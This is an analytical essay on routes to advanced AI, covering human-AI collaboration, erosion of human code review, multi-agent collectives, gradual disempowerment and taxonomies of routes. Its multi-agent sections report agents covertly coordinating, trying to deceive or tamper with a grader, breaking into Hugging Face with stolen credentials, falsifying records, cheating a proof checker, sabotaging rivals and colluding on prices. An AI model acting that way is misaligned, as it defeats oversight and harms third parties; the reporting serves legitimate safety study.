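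In December 2025 Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, proposed co-improvement as an alternative to AI that improves itself. People and AI would do AI research together, and each is supposed to make the other more capable. The AI would help choose problems, design experiments, analyse failures and develop safety methods. Developers would build benchmarks for these skills and train models on them, much as they have for coding.

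Weston and Foerster claim that humans and AI working as one system would be both faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. They expect it to be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things. Past breakthroughs needed new data and new methods together, and researchers tried many combinations that failed before finding the right one. An AI partner that shortened this search would speed up progress before any AI could do the research alone. This is plausible for today's models. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, an experienced researcher could have told the agents on the second day that their project was going badly.

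Weston and Foerster argue that collaboration is safer because people who take part at every step can see where the research is going and change its direction. A system that works alone might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" without regard to what people need. They also favour publishing results openly, with some limits to prevent misuse, so that people outside the company can check the work.

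Weston and Foerster's position paper includes no experiments, and its two claims are compatible only for a while. They expect AI to eventually surpass people at every task by a large margin. Waiting for a human partner would then slow the research down, so a company that had chosen co-improvement for its speed would have a reason to abandon it. They also admit that success would probably produce a superintelligence with the "ability to self-improve". The skills that make an AI a good research partner are mostly the same ones it would need to do the research alone.

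Co-improvement might still leave people better prepared for such a system, if it improved the people too. One test would be to ask a company's researchers to explain, without help from their latest model, how it was trained and why the method works. If they couldn't, the company would be practising AI self-improvement, even though people were involved.

### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, designed a more structured kind of cooperation. He described it with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in 2018, when all three were connected with OpenAI. Iterated amplification starts with a person and a model that imitates her on simple questions, and then repeats two steps:

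1. *Amplify.* The person takes a question that is too hard for her alone and divides it into easier ones. Copies of the model answer these, and she combines the answers.
2. *Distil.* Developers train a new model to give the same final answer directly, without the person or the copies.

The new model then becomes her assistant for harder questions. If H is the person and Mₙ is the model after n rounds,

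Mₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Mₙ))

Suppose the question is whether a city should build a tram line. The person might ask one copy of the model how many people would use it, another what it would cost and a third which streets it would block. If she consults ten copies each time, the first new model should match the work of 11 people, the second 111 and the third 1,111, though nobody has to manage more than ten assistants.

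The process resembles AlphaZero's, with the person and her assistants in place of the search through possible moves. It is attractive because a person leads the team in every round, which should keep the model's aims close to hers even when its abilities far exceed hers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model can learn any trick that gets a high score.

This depends on breaking hard questions into parts that somebody can answer without seeing the whole. A budget divides up well, but a new scientific concept may not, because the difficult step is working out what the parts are. Errors can also build up. If the person needs all ten answers to be right and each is right 99% of the time, her conclusion is right about 90% of the time. A model that learned to copy her conclusions would also be right about 90% of the time, and if she then needed ten of its answers to be right,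 her next conclusion would be right only about 37% of the time. She would have to catch mistakes along the way, for example by asking for the same answer by two methods.

Distillation is also still training, so a model could learn to give the person's answers without adopting her aims. Christiano and his co-authors tried the method on five small algorithmic problems, using a simple program in place of the person. The results were reasonable evidence that the training loop could work, but they couldn't show whether people are good at dividing up real problems.

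### When a person adds anything

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and make errors independently of each other. The person is right 80% of the time. The table shows the results for an AI that is right 90% of the time and for one that is right 99% of the time.

| | AI right 90% | AI right 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 792 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 198 |
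| Only the person right | 80 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 2 |

The team gives the answer the person and the AI agree on, or the person chooses between their answers if they disagree. With the weaker AI, they disagree on 260 questions. The AI is right on 180 of these, so the team does better than the AI alone only if the person picks the correct answer more than 180 times, or in over 69% of disagreements.

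In general, if the person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, she has to pick the right side with a probability greater than

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

With the better AI, she must choose correctly on 198 of the 206 questions on which they disagree, or 96%, to do as well as she would by always siding with the AI. She can do better only by finding some of the eight questions on which she is right. The possible gain is also smaller, because perfect choices would raise the team's accuracy only from 99% to 99.8%, compared with 90% to 98% with the weaker AI.

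It is generous to assume that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, because questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other. Suppose the person is still right on 800 questions overall, but gets only 20 of the weaker AI's 100 mistakes right instead of 80. She then has to pick the right answer in 86% of their disagreements for the team to match the AI alone. Even if she always picked correctly, the team would get only 92% of the questions right.

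She might do better by answering only the questions the AI is likely to get wrong, if the AI could identify those and pass them to her. In open-ended work, she can also add something the AI left out, such as that the client hates glass stairs. The calculation therefore applies best to tasks like approving a loan or reading a scan, where two judges answer the same question and only one answer counts.

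### What the experiments found

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. They measured differences by Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The teams beat people working alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

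The result depended on which partner was stronger. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams did 0.46 better than the stronger partner when that was the person and 0.54 worse when it was the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that teams tended to lose on decisions and gain on creating content. It also reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss, which left some hope that newer systems would be better partners.

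A larger follow-up has so far not supported that hope. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all absent from the first study. Teams again beat people alone, with a g of 0.53, which puts the average team at about the 70th percentile of people without AI. But teams did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by a g of 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included an AI working alone, so most of this research could not have detected that adding a person made the results worse.

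Teams did better when the two partners handled different parts of the task, as the calculation would suggest. This is a correlation across studies, so something else about those experiments may explain it. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because the higher-scoring partner in an experiment may have been partly lucky. Results varied widely between studies, the agents may have misread some papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. Many of the models tested were probably old by the time the papers got through peer review. Newer models would more often be the stronger partner, the case in which teams did worst in 2024.

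The people in these experiments don't have to be careless to make a team less accurate than the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. If it was a yes-or-no task and people and the AI made errors independently, people picked the right side in about 60% of disagreements. That is better than chance, but they needed to pick correctly in about 69% of disagreements to match the AI alone.

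### Where AI researchers still need help

Short experiments may understate what people contribute, because their main advantage could be in long projects where nobody has written down the right answer. Some evidence comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents for every workday of their own.

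Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI measured this itself, using an AI classifier to judge success and leaving out tasks whose outcome was unclear. The agents may not have needed every intervention, since people interrupt competent colleagues too. Still, the agents evidently did much of this work with people.

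High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is close to the division of labour that Licklider proposed. But the company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input.

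### Code that nobody has time to read

A common assurance about powerful AI is that a human will remain "in the loop", which usually means somebody must approve what the AI does. Software companies already work this way, with programmers submitting each code change as a pull request for a colleague to review before it goes in.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one company that set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to its target in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

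| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and there were more reviewers, so the total amount of careful review went up. But with three times as many changes to read, the number that passed without a written comment from a reviewer roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer also approved twice as many changes as before without commenting.

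The company didn't obviously suffer from the lost review. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. The researchers point out that these measures would miss slow damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain, and that they studied only one, unusually enthusiastic company. Perhaps most of the lost review was never very useful, or perhaps nobody has yet needed to understand the code in a hurry.

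Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Changes from people with little stake in the code were merged with less scrutiny than those from core members, which is the opposite of cautious practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied tens of thousands of merged pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen for all kinds of code. AI-written changes also got fewer reviews, but that gap vanished when each contributor was weighted equally, so a few very active people may account for it.

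### Whether a person in the loop has control

A reviewer who approves a change without understanding it has the authority to stop it but no reason to do so. This arrangement does well on the third of the four questions about control, at least on paper, but badly on the second. If something goes wrong, the company can use her approval mainly to assign blame.

As AI becomes more reliable, careful human checking becomes harder to justify. Suppose one in a hundred of the changes an AI makes has a serious fault, and checking each change properly takes half an hour. A reviewer will then spend an average of 50 hours for each fault she finds. If the AI improves until only one change in a thousand is faulty, she will spend 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Few people can stay alert for that long with nothing to find, and a manager looking at her results will question whether her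 job is needed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. It can lead people to overlook evidence in front of them because the machine has already given an answer. People can also trust a machine too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own judgment, so the predictions didn't improve their average performance. Telling reviewers to trust AI less would therefore make some of them worse. They need to know *when* to distrust it, which is the same skill the disagreement calculation requires.

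Companies can try to counter inattention by having reviewers record their own answers before seeing the AI's, which keeps the reviewers' errors more independent of the AI's. They could also add deliberately faulty changes to the review queue and count how many reviewers catch, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans to test their staff. Both methods take time, but managers could at least use the second to check whether human review was catching faults.

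It also matters who is in the loop. A junior engineer with forty changes in her queue and a target to meet has little power to hold up a project her boss wants finished, and the public isn't in the loop at all.

Competition adds pressure to remove the person altogether. The faster AI works, the more human review slows it down. A company that drops the review avoids this delay, and it also gains accuracy if the reviewer was making decisions worse. A company that removes people while they still improve the result loses business, but once they no longer improve it, companies that keep them lose business instead.

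Companies could gradually lose much of their human control through steps that each look sensible, without ever deciding to give it up. The software company in He and colleagues' study measured success mainly by counting merged pull requests, which captured the extra output but not the loss of human review.

### Staying to decide the aims

The best reply is that people don't need to be skilled to have a say. Someone who hires an architect usually can't design a building, but she decides whether she wants a house or a shop, and the architect can't overrule her, however skilled he is. The calculation about disagreements doesn't apply to this choice, because there is no correct answer that the architect knows better than she does. People could likewise keep deciding what AI systems are for, even after they themselves had stopped contributing to the work.

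Correspondence chess already works a bit like a combined human-AI system. The human player enters the tournament, chooses an opening he enjoys and makes every move, though he would usually be foolish to overrule the engine. He remains because chess players want a contest between people, and their federation runs one. Weston and Foerster similarly want people to remain a "necessary" part of all decision-making. If AI does surpass people at every task, people will be necessary only where other people insist on involving them.

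Laws can require humans to make certain decisions. A court needs a judge even if software predicts her rulings perfectly, and a country could require a minister to decide whether to build a power station. Such rules cause little delay if they cover only large choices. Setting a project's purpose once a month hardly slows it, whereas having a person approve every line of code holds up the work constantly. Competition is therefore much less likely to remove people who set aims than people who check the work. The exceptions are contests in which minutes matter, such as air defence, where each side may fear that the other has stopped waiting for a human.

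An AI might also learn to predict what people want better than they can express it, and a company could then propose acting on its predictions without asking them. That would be fine for ordering groceries. For larger choices, predicting what someone will decide is a poor substitute for letting her decide, partly because people often work out what they want by arguing about it. An election forecast also wouldn't give the losers any reason to accept the result.

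A more serious difficulty is that people can't choose aims well without knowing what would follow from them. Suppose a mayor who knows nothing about transport tells an AI to make the city's buses more reliable. It cancels the least reliable routes, which are the long ones to the poor suburbs. The buses become more reliable, as she asked, and page 60 of the monthly summary mentions the change. She never wanted this and still has the authority to reverse it, but she has to find out first, and she may depend on the same AI to tell her. To keep real control over the aims, the city would need some people who can still read a timetable and whose job is to look for what the summary left out, even if they couldn't run the buses themselves.

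## Many systems that reach human level together

A team can also consist entirely of machines. Such a team could do most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person, even if each machine alone were very bad at most of them.

### How a group can do what no member can

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this possibility patchwork AGI. Their example is a financial report that four agents produce together and none could produce alone. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth runs code to find the trends. The first agent then summarizes the results.

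What the group can do depends heavily on the dispatcher that assigns the work. Suppose ten programs can each do a different tenth of an office worker's tasks. Together they cover the whole job, but if the dispatcher picks the right program only 80% of the time, the group completes at most 80% of simple tasks. If a task has five parts that need different programs, the chance that all five go to the right programs is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A better dispatcher could therefore suddenly make the group much more capable without any change to its members.

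Specialisation also saves money, because few tasks justify the price of the most capable model. A model can take in only so much text at once, but with a shared memory it can use a one-page note from an agent that has read a thousand pages. In a market, an agent that lacks a skill could buy it from another, and prices would help it decide whether the work was worth paying for. All of this requires agents made by different companies to communicate, which is why Tomašev and colleagues think common standards may matter as much as better agents.

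A patchwork could include people too. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the machines set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs.

Nobody would announce such a system, and it might go unnoticed for some time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that stay in close contact. A company could check its own agents for these signs, but no one can see all the agents on the internet.

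The patchwork hypothesis assumes that the individual agents are below human level. That assumption was more plausible in 2025 than it is now, when a single model may already match the median person on most tasks. Genewein and colleagues discuss groups of agents mainly as a way to get from human level to superintelligence, which may be the more important role for such groups.

### Drexler's services

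The engineer K. Eric Drexler had proposed a similar idea years earlier. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) started from the tasks AI products perform for people, whereas writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined one mind with its own goals. A translation service, for instance, could become better than any human translator without any plans for the world.

If developers kept adding AI services, including ones that develop new services, they would eventually cover nearly every task. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. Recursive self-improvement would still happen, but through many separate tools for designing, training and testing AI, so no machine would need to rewrite itself.

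Drexler thinks a collection of AI services would be safer than a general agent. Each service has a bounded task, and a system made of goal-directed parts need not pursue any goal as a whole. He also thinks services can compete and check one another's work, because collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. He concedes that the services could still empower criminals, get people addicted or help somebody build a dangerous agent.

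Drexler also argued that general agents would offer no compelling value, which now looks wrong. Companies sell general models that work through long tasks by themselves, presumably because customers would rather hand over a whole job than buy many services and connect them. Genewein and colleagues observe that the "specialists" in today's AI groups are often one general model with different prompts. A translation service built this way is assigned only translation, but its underlying model can do much more. Developers can still follow Drexler's advice by restricting what each agent can access, but they have to choose to do so, and it makes the product less useful.

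### A firm, a market and a crowd of copies

Collectives differ in who directs them. In the simplest kind, copies of one model take orders from a coordinator. A large human company needs many layers of managers because each manager can talk to only a few people at a time, but an AI coordinator could talk to every copy directly. The group's aims would come mostly from the coordinator's instructions.

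In a market, agents with different owners buy from one another and compete. Each has an aim, but nobody sets an aim for the market as a whole. If the police shut down one seller, its rivals take its customers.

A group agent is more unified than a market, but its views are not simply those of a leader. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some groups have beliefs and aims of their own. Their argument relies on a puzzle about voting. Suppose a company launches a product only if it is safe and will sell, and three directors vote on each question:

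| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, the majority votes contradict one another. If the company follows the majority on safety and sales, it must launch a product that two of its three directors oppose. If it follows the majority on the launch, it must reject an answer on safety or sales that most of them accept. Either way, the company's position is more than a summary of the directors' views. An auditor who questioned every agent in an AI group could likewise learn what each one thinks and still not know what the group will do.

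A collection of programs, like a group of people, counts as one agent if it can reach a joint position, act on it and maintain it when members are replaced. A firm meets this standard because it has a procedure for settling disagreements, acts on the result, and keeps its contracts after everyone who signed them has left. The market for airliners involves just as many people but can't make a contract or revise a decision. Whether a group is intelligent depends instead on what it can do, and people could test a market's ability in the same way as a firm's, by giving it a task and grading the result.

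Firms are often cited, correctly, as evidence that a group can do more than any of its members. No employee of an aircraft maker could build an airliner alone, for example. But the employees already have human-level intelligence, so one of them may notice a problem that is nobody's job. A group of narrow programs has no member that can do this. The success of firms is therefore better evidence that human-level agents could together exceed human level than that narrow programs could together reach it.

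### Whether more agents help

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the best test so far of whether agents gain from working together. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws and produced 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws and produced 6.5 million tokens.

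The apparent threefold gain per token is partly due to where the group searched. About half of the flaws it found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Excluding those, the group found about five flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about three, which Anthropic calls comparable. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group's main advantage may have been the freedom to choose where to search. Some of its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

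Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game, whose parts had to fit together. Ten agents form 45 pairs whose work might conflict, and 80 form 3,160. With two older models, the share of code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the groups grew. Most of the newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

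Groups can even do worse than a single agent. In another experiment, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts given to all four supported the wrong choice, and the facts given to only one agent supported the right one. Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Human committees also tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

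A lead agent can help if its job includes checking the other agents' work. In the research projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran, subordinate agents misreported or invented results five times. The lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

Groups of identical models have a further limit, because they tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the game at once, 18 gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. Suppose n agents estimate a quantity and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. Averaging their answers reduces the error only as much as averaging k independent answers would, where

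k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the judgment of a thousand agents is worth about as much as that of two independent ones, and if ρ is 0.1, about as much as that of ten. This limit doesn't apply to searching, because a thousand agents can still look in a thousand places if somebody sends them there. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of identical models can gain beyond working in parallel.

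### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI agents organising themselves happened by accident. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimated that 30–40% of these tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for others in a shared software store.

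*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents used this message board and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 90% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the answers to their tasks without breaking into anything. But they expected a grader to read the records of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw, so they looked for ways to deceive the grader or tamper with it. An agent with a large budget, called PHASEONE[big], directed several of these projects and sent hundreds of assignments. Other agents appointed owners for shared tools and made rules for vetoing risky actions.

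Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances so that others could learn from the results. One still had most of its budget when others urged it to end its run this way. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next day, agents broke into its servers, spread through its systems, and eventually reached private database records and code. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

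Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader, not to steal answers. They analysed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 had expressed an interest in how the grader worked. This interest was the main motive for about 60, while around 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many also wrote about helping their "peers". As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents feared. The attack was no use even for cheating, because the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

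The agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One called it malicious and refused to join. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.

The basic events are well supported, but the figures on motive are less certain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact their report. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. At least 96 transcripts contained small falsifications that agents had made while testing ways to alter their records. However, the agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which they apparently didn't expect the grader to read, and this supports METR's interpretation.

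The board resembled a firm in some ways. Its agents shared an aim that nobody at OpenAI had chosen, and they made sacrifices for it. When PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the board, was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a successor. But the board had no reliable way to settle disagreements, and the attack faded once the coordinators were gone. It was perhaps halfway to being a group agent. The investigators think the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, though they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

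One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

### A conference with cheats and whistleblowers

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar breakdown in a simulated scientific conference. According to tbreak, they ran 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a different mathematical speciality. The agents had 71 mathematical problems to solve. They shared a library of results and could send public and private messages.

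One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs. Fake solutions then spread through the library and covered all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Some first tried to write honest proofs but cheated after other agents repeatedly beat them with fake ones.

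Other agents checked the fakes and objected to them without human prompting. Import AI (2026) reports that one filed formal bug reports and announced that it would stop work until somebody restored the conference's integrity. Another wrote on the public board, "This conference is a sham!" The forum user skybrian points out in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* that nobody was monitoring the complaint box.

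The agents that cheated and the agents that reported them were copies of the same model, so testing one copy would not have revealed how the group would behave. Small differences in role and timing seem to have been enough to make some cheat and others report it. The study also counts against the obvious remedy of forbidding agents to communicate, because the channels that spread the cheat also let other agents discover it, as The Next Web explains. Paglieri and colleagues suggest rules and graduated penalties that the agents help to make, much as some villages manage shared pastures. That might work, though someone would still have to read the agents' complaints.

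### Inspecting and stopping a collective

The instructions given to each agent aren't enough on their own to predict the aims of the group. OpenAI told no agent to attack Hugging Face. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents that didn't know about one another received harmless instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. They assumed somebody was obstructing them and began to sabotage one another, for example by locking rivals' accounts. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, but conflicts between copies of two older models mostly ended by force or never ended.

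A narrow service, such as a translator, is easier to inspect than a general agent because people can compare its translations with good ones and deny it access to everything else. But *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points to a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is. A hundred reliable services might still bring down a network if they all retried a failed request at once. Anthropic saw something like this when its agents competed for a limited system and sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

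Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think a collective could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can watch and regulate messages between agents but can't read a model's parameters. They propose closed markets where every agent has a verified owner and leaves a tamper-proof record. Trading would automatically slow or halt if activity surged, and agents would pay for harm such as filling a shared database with junk.

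This design is sensible for agents that stay inside the market, but some may not. The agents in July were not supposed to be able to communicate, yet they built their own message board. Even when messages are visible, there may be too many to read. The METR investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI access to make sense of one week. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents could win customers from careful ones unless buyers will pay more for a safety certificate.

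Another weakness is that competing systems can collude. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, competing agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched one another's public prices to the penny. This counts against Drexler's hope that rival services would keep one another honest, although matching prices is much easier than jointly hiding a dangerous plan.

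A collective may also have no single off switch. Before the July attack, OpenAI had found agents leaving messages in its software store. It paused some evaluations and replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the old message board, but new agents built another within two days. Stopping a group therefore means tracking every task its members have passed to other agents, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend, and removing whatever led them to organise. OpenAI owned all the computers its agents were meant to use, but in an open market hundreds of companies, each with customers waiting, would have to agree to stop.

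### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, the institutions will have less incentive to do what people want.

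Each step could be legal and even popular. A bank might replace its loan officers with software because the software makes fewer mistakes, and its rivals might follow. Anthropic expects that some institutions will come to consist only of AI agents where agents are faster or cheaper than people. Losses of human control can also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits lobbying for laws that make workers even less necessary. Because no one would have planned the result, there would be no culprit to arrest or rogue system to shut down.

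The main reply to the argument that people would gradually be disempowered is that they would still own the machines and have the vote. If the AI systems were aligned, they would serve their owners, warn them if they were losing influence and help them organise to stop it. A retired person does no work but still controls her savings, because the law protects them. On this view, gradual disempowerment would require either misaligned AI or people who knowingly allowed it.

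The reply shows that the outcome isn't inevitable, but it assumes that most people own something or have a vote that counts. An AI system that serves its owner perfectly doesn't help someone who owns no AI and has lost her job. People might also understand the problem and still fail to prevent it, because a company that kept its human staff for the common good would lose business to competitors that didn't.

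Oil-rich countries are a useful comparison. Some governments funded by oil rather than taxes on their people's work have neglected or oppressed those people. Norway's has not, probably in part because the country was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. If the comparison holds, people would do best to secure their share of ownership and political power while employers and governments still need them.

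## Are these all the routes there are?

The six routes are the proposals that have attracted serious advocates. Nobody derived them from a theory of how intelligence can arise, so there could easily be a seventh. Earlier writers compiled their own lists, and no two are the same.

### Three earlier lists

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Computer interfaces might become so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

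Nick Bostrom listed five routes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of the book, gives them as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues described four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence.

| | Vinge | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
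|---|---|---|---|
| Building or training AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, as scaling |
| A new AI paradigm | Under AI | Under AI | Yes |
| Self-improving AI | As a consequence | Under AI | Yes |
| Whole brain emulation | No | Yes | No |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Networks or groups | Yes, including people | Yes, including people | Yes, of AI agents |
| Biological enhancement | Yes | Yes | No |

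The lists disagree partly because they answer different questions. Vinge and Bostrom asked how anything could become more intelligent than people are now, so they included ways of improving people. Genewein and colleagues start with a machine that has already reached human level and ask what happens next.

Other omissions are real gaps. Vinge left out emulation, although five years earlier the roboticist Hans Moravec had described moving a mind into a computer. Genewein and colleagues also leave it out. But a human-level machine could help researchers map brains, so emulations might well arrive after AGI and add to what machines can do. Bostrom's list includes too much, since he thought one of its routes, interfaces, was unlikely to produce superintelligence.

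The items also overlap. Bostrom's single entry for AI covers three of DeepMind's four pathways. Ding and Wang write that the literature "converges" on those four, citing Bostrom's book as part of that literature, but only networks appear in roughly the same form in both Bostrom's list and DeepMind's.

A list of routes also depends on who compiles it. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups of researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. Whole brain emulation was chosen by 46% of respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI.

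### What a complete list would take

A list of routes is complete if it has a place for every process that could produce human-level machine intelligence. Collecting proposals can't ensure this, because some routes may not have been proposed yet. The only sure method is to divide the possibilities with a question whose answers cover every case, such as whether a system includes a living brain. But the group without a brain would contain trained models, emulations and markets of AI agents, which have very little in common.

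Adding "anything else" at the end also completes any list, but it can make the list less useful. For example, a weather forecast of "sun, rain or something else" is never wrong, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

DeepMind's entry for paradigm shifts comes close to this. Genewein and colleagues call predicting such shifts "near impossible". A slowdown in the current approach might give people some warning, but otherwise the entry is mainly a reminder to leave some probability for routes not on the list.

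A vague entry has the same weakness even if it turns out to be right. Vinge's "awake" computers arguably cover today's models, if we set aside whether those models are awake. But nobody could have guessed from his 1993 list that companies would build such systems by training them to predict an enormous amount of human writing. That training matters far more to the systems' goals and knowledge than the fact that they run on computers.

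### Three questions that sort the routes

It helps to ask three separate questions about any proposal:

1. Do its makers copy the design from something that already thinks, or discover a new one?
2. Who does the improving?
3. Where does the thinking take place?

The familiar routes answer different questions from this list. In the table, "open" means that the route allows any answer.

| Route | Copied or discovered | Who improves it | Where it thinks |
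|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Mostly discovered | People | In a model |
| Self-improvement | Open | AI | Open |
| Emulation | Copied | Open | In a simulated brain |
| Merger | Open | Open | In a brain and a machine, joined |
| Cooperation | Open | Open | In people and machines, separately |
| Collective | Open | Open | In many machines |

A machine intelligence could be both self-improving and a collective, since self-improvement concerns who does the improving and a collective concerns where the thinking takes place. Asking which will come first therefore doesn't make much sense.

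One project can follow several routes at once. Suppose a company trains a model and sets thousands of copies to work together on training its successor, while human researchers choose the projects and judge the results. This combines training, self-improvement, a collective and cooperation. Leading AI companies already do something like this, though people still do a good deal of the work. A company that emulated a neuroscientist and employed a thousand copies of her to improve the emulation would combine emulation, a collective and self-improvement.

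The distinction between copying intelligence and discovering it is a matter of degree. Neuromorphic AI, for example, copies only some principles of the brain. Training can also combine the two. Pretraining copies much of human behaviour from text, though not the brain that produced it, while reinforcement learning can discover methods that no person has used.

A system's design is also separate from its material. *Biological superintelligence*, a forum post, calls an intelligence "biological" if its functional architecture closely resembles a human brain's, even if it runs on ordinary chips. Engineers could also arrange living cells in a way that resembles no brain.

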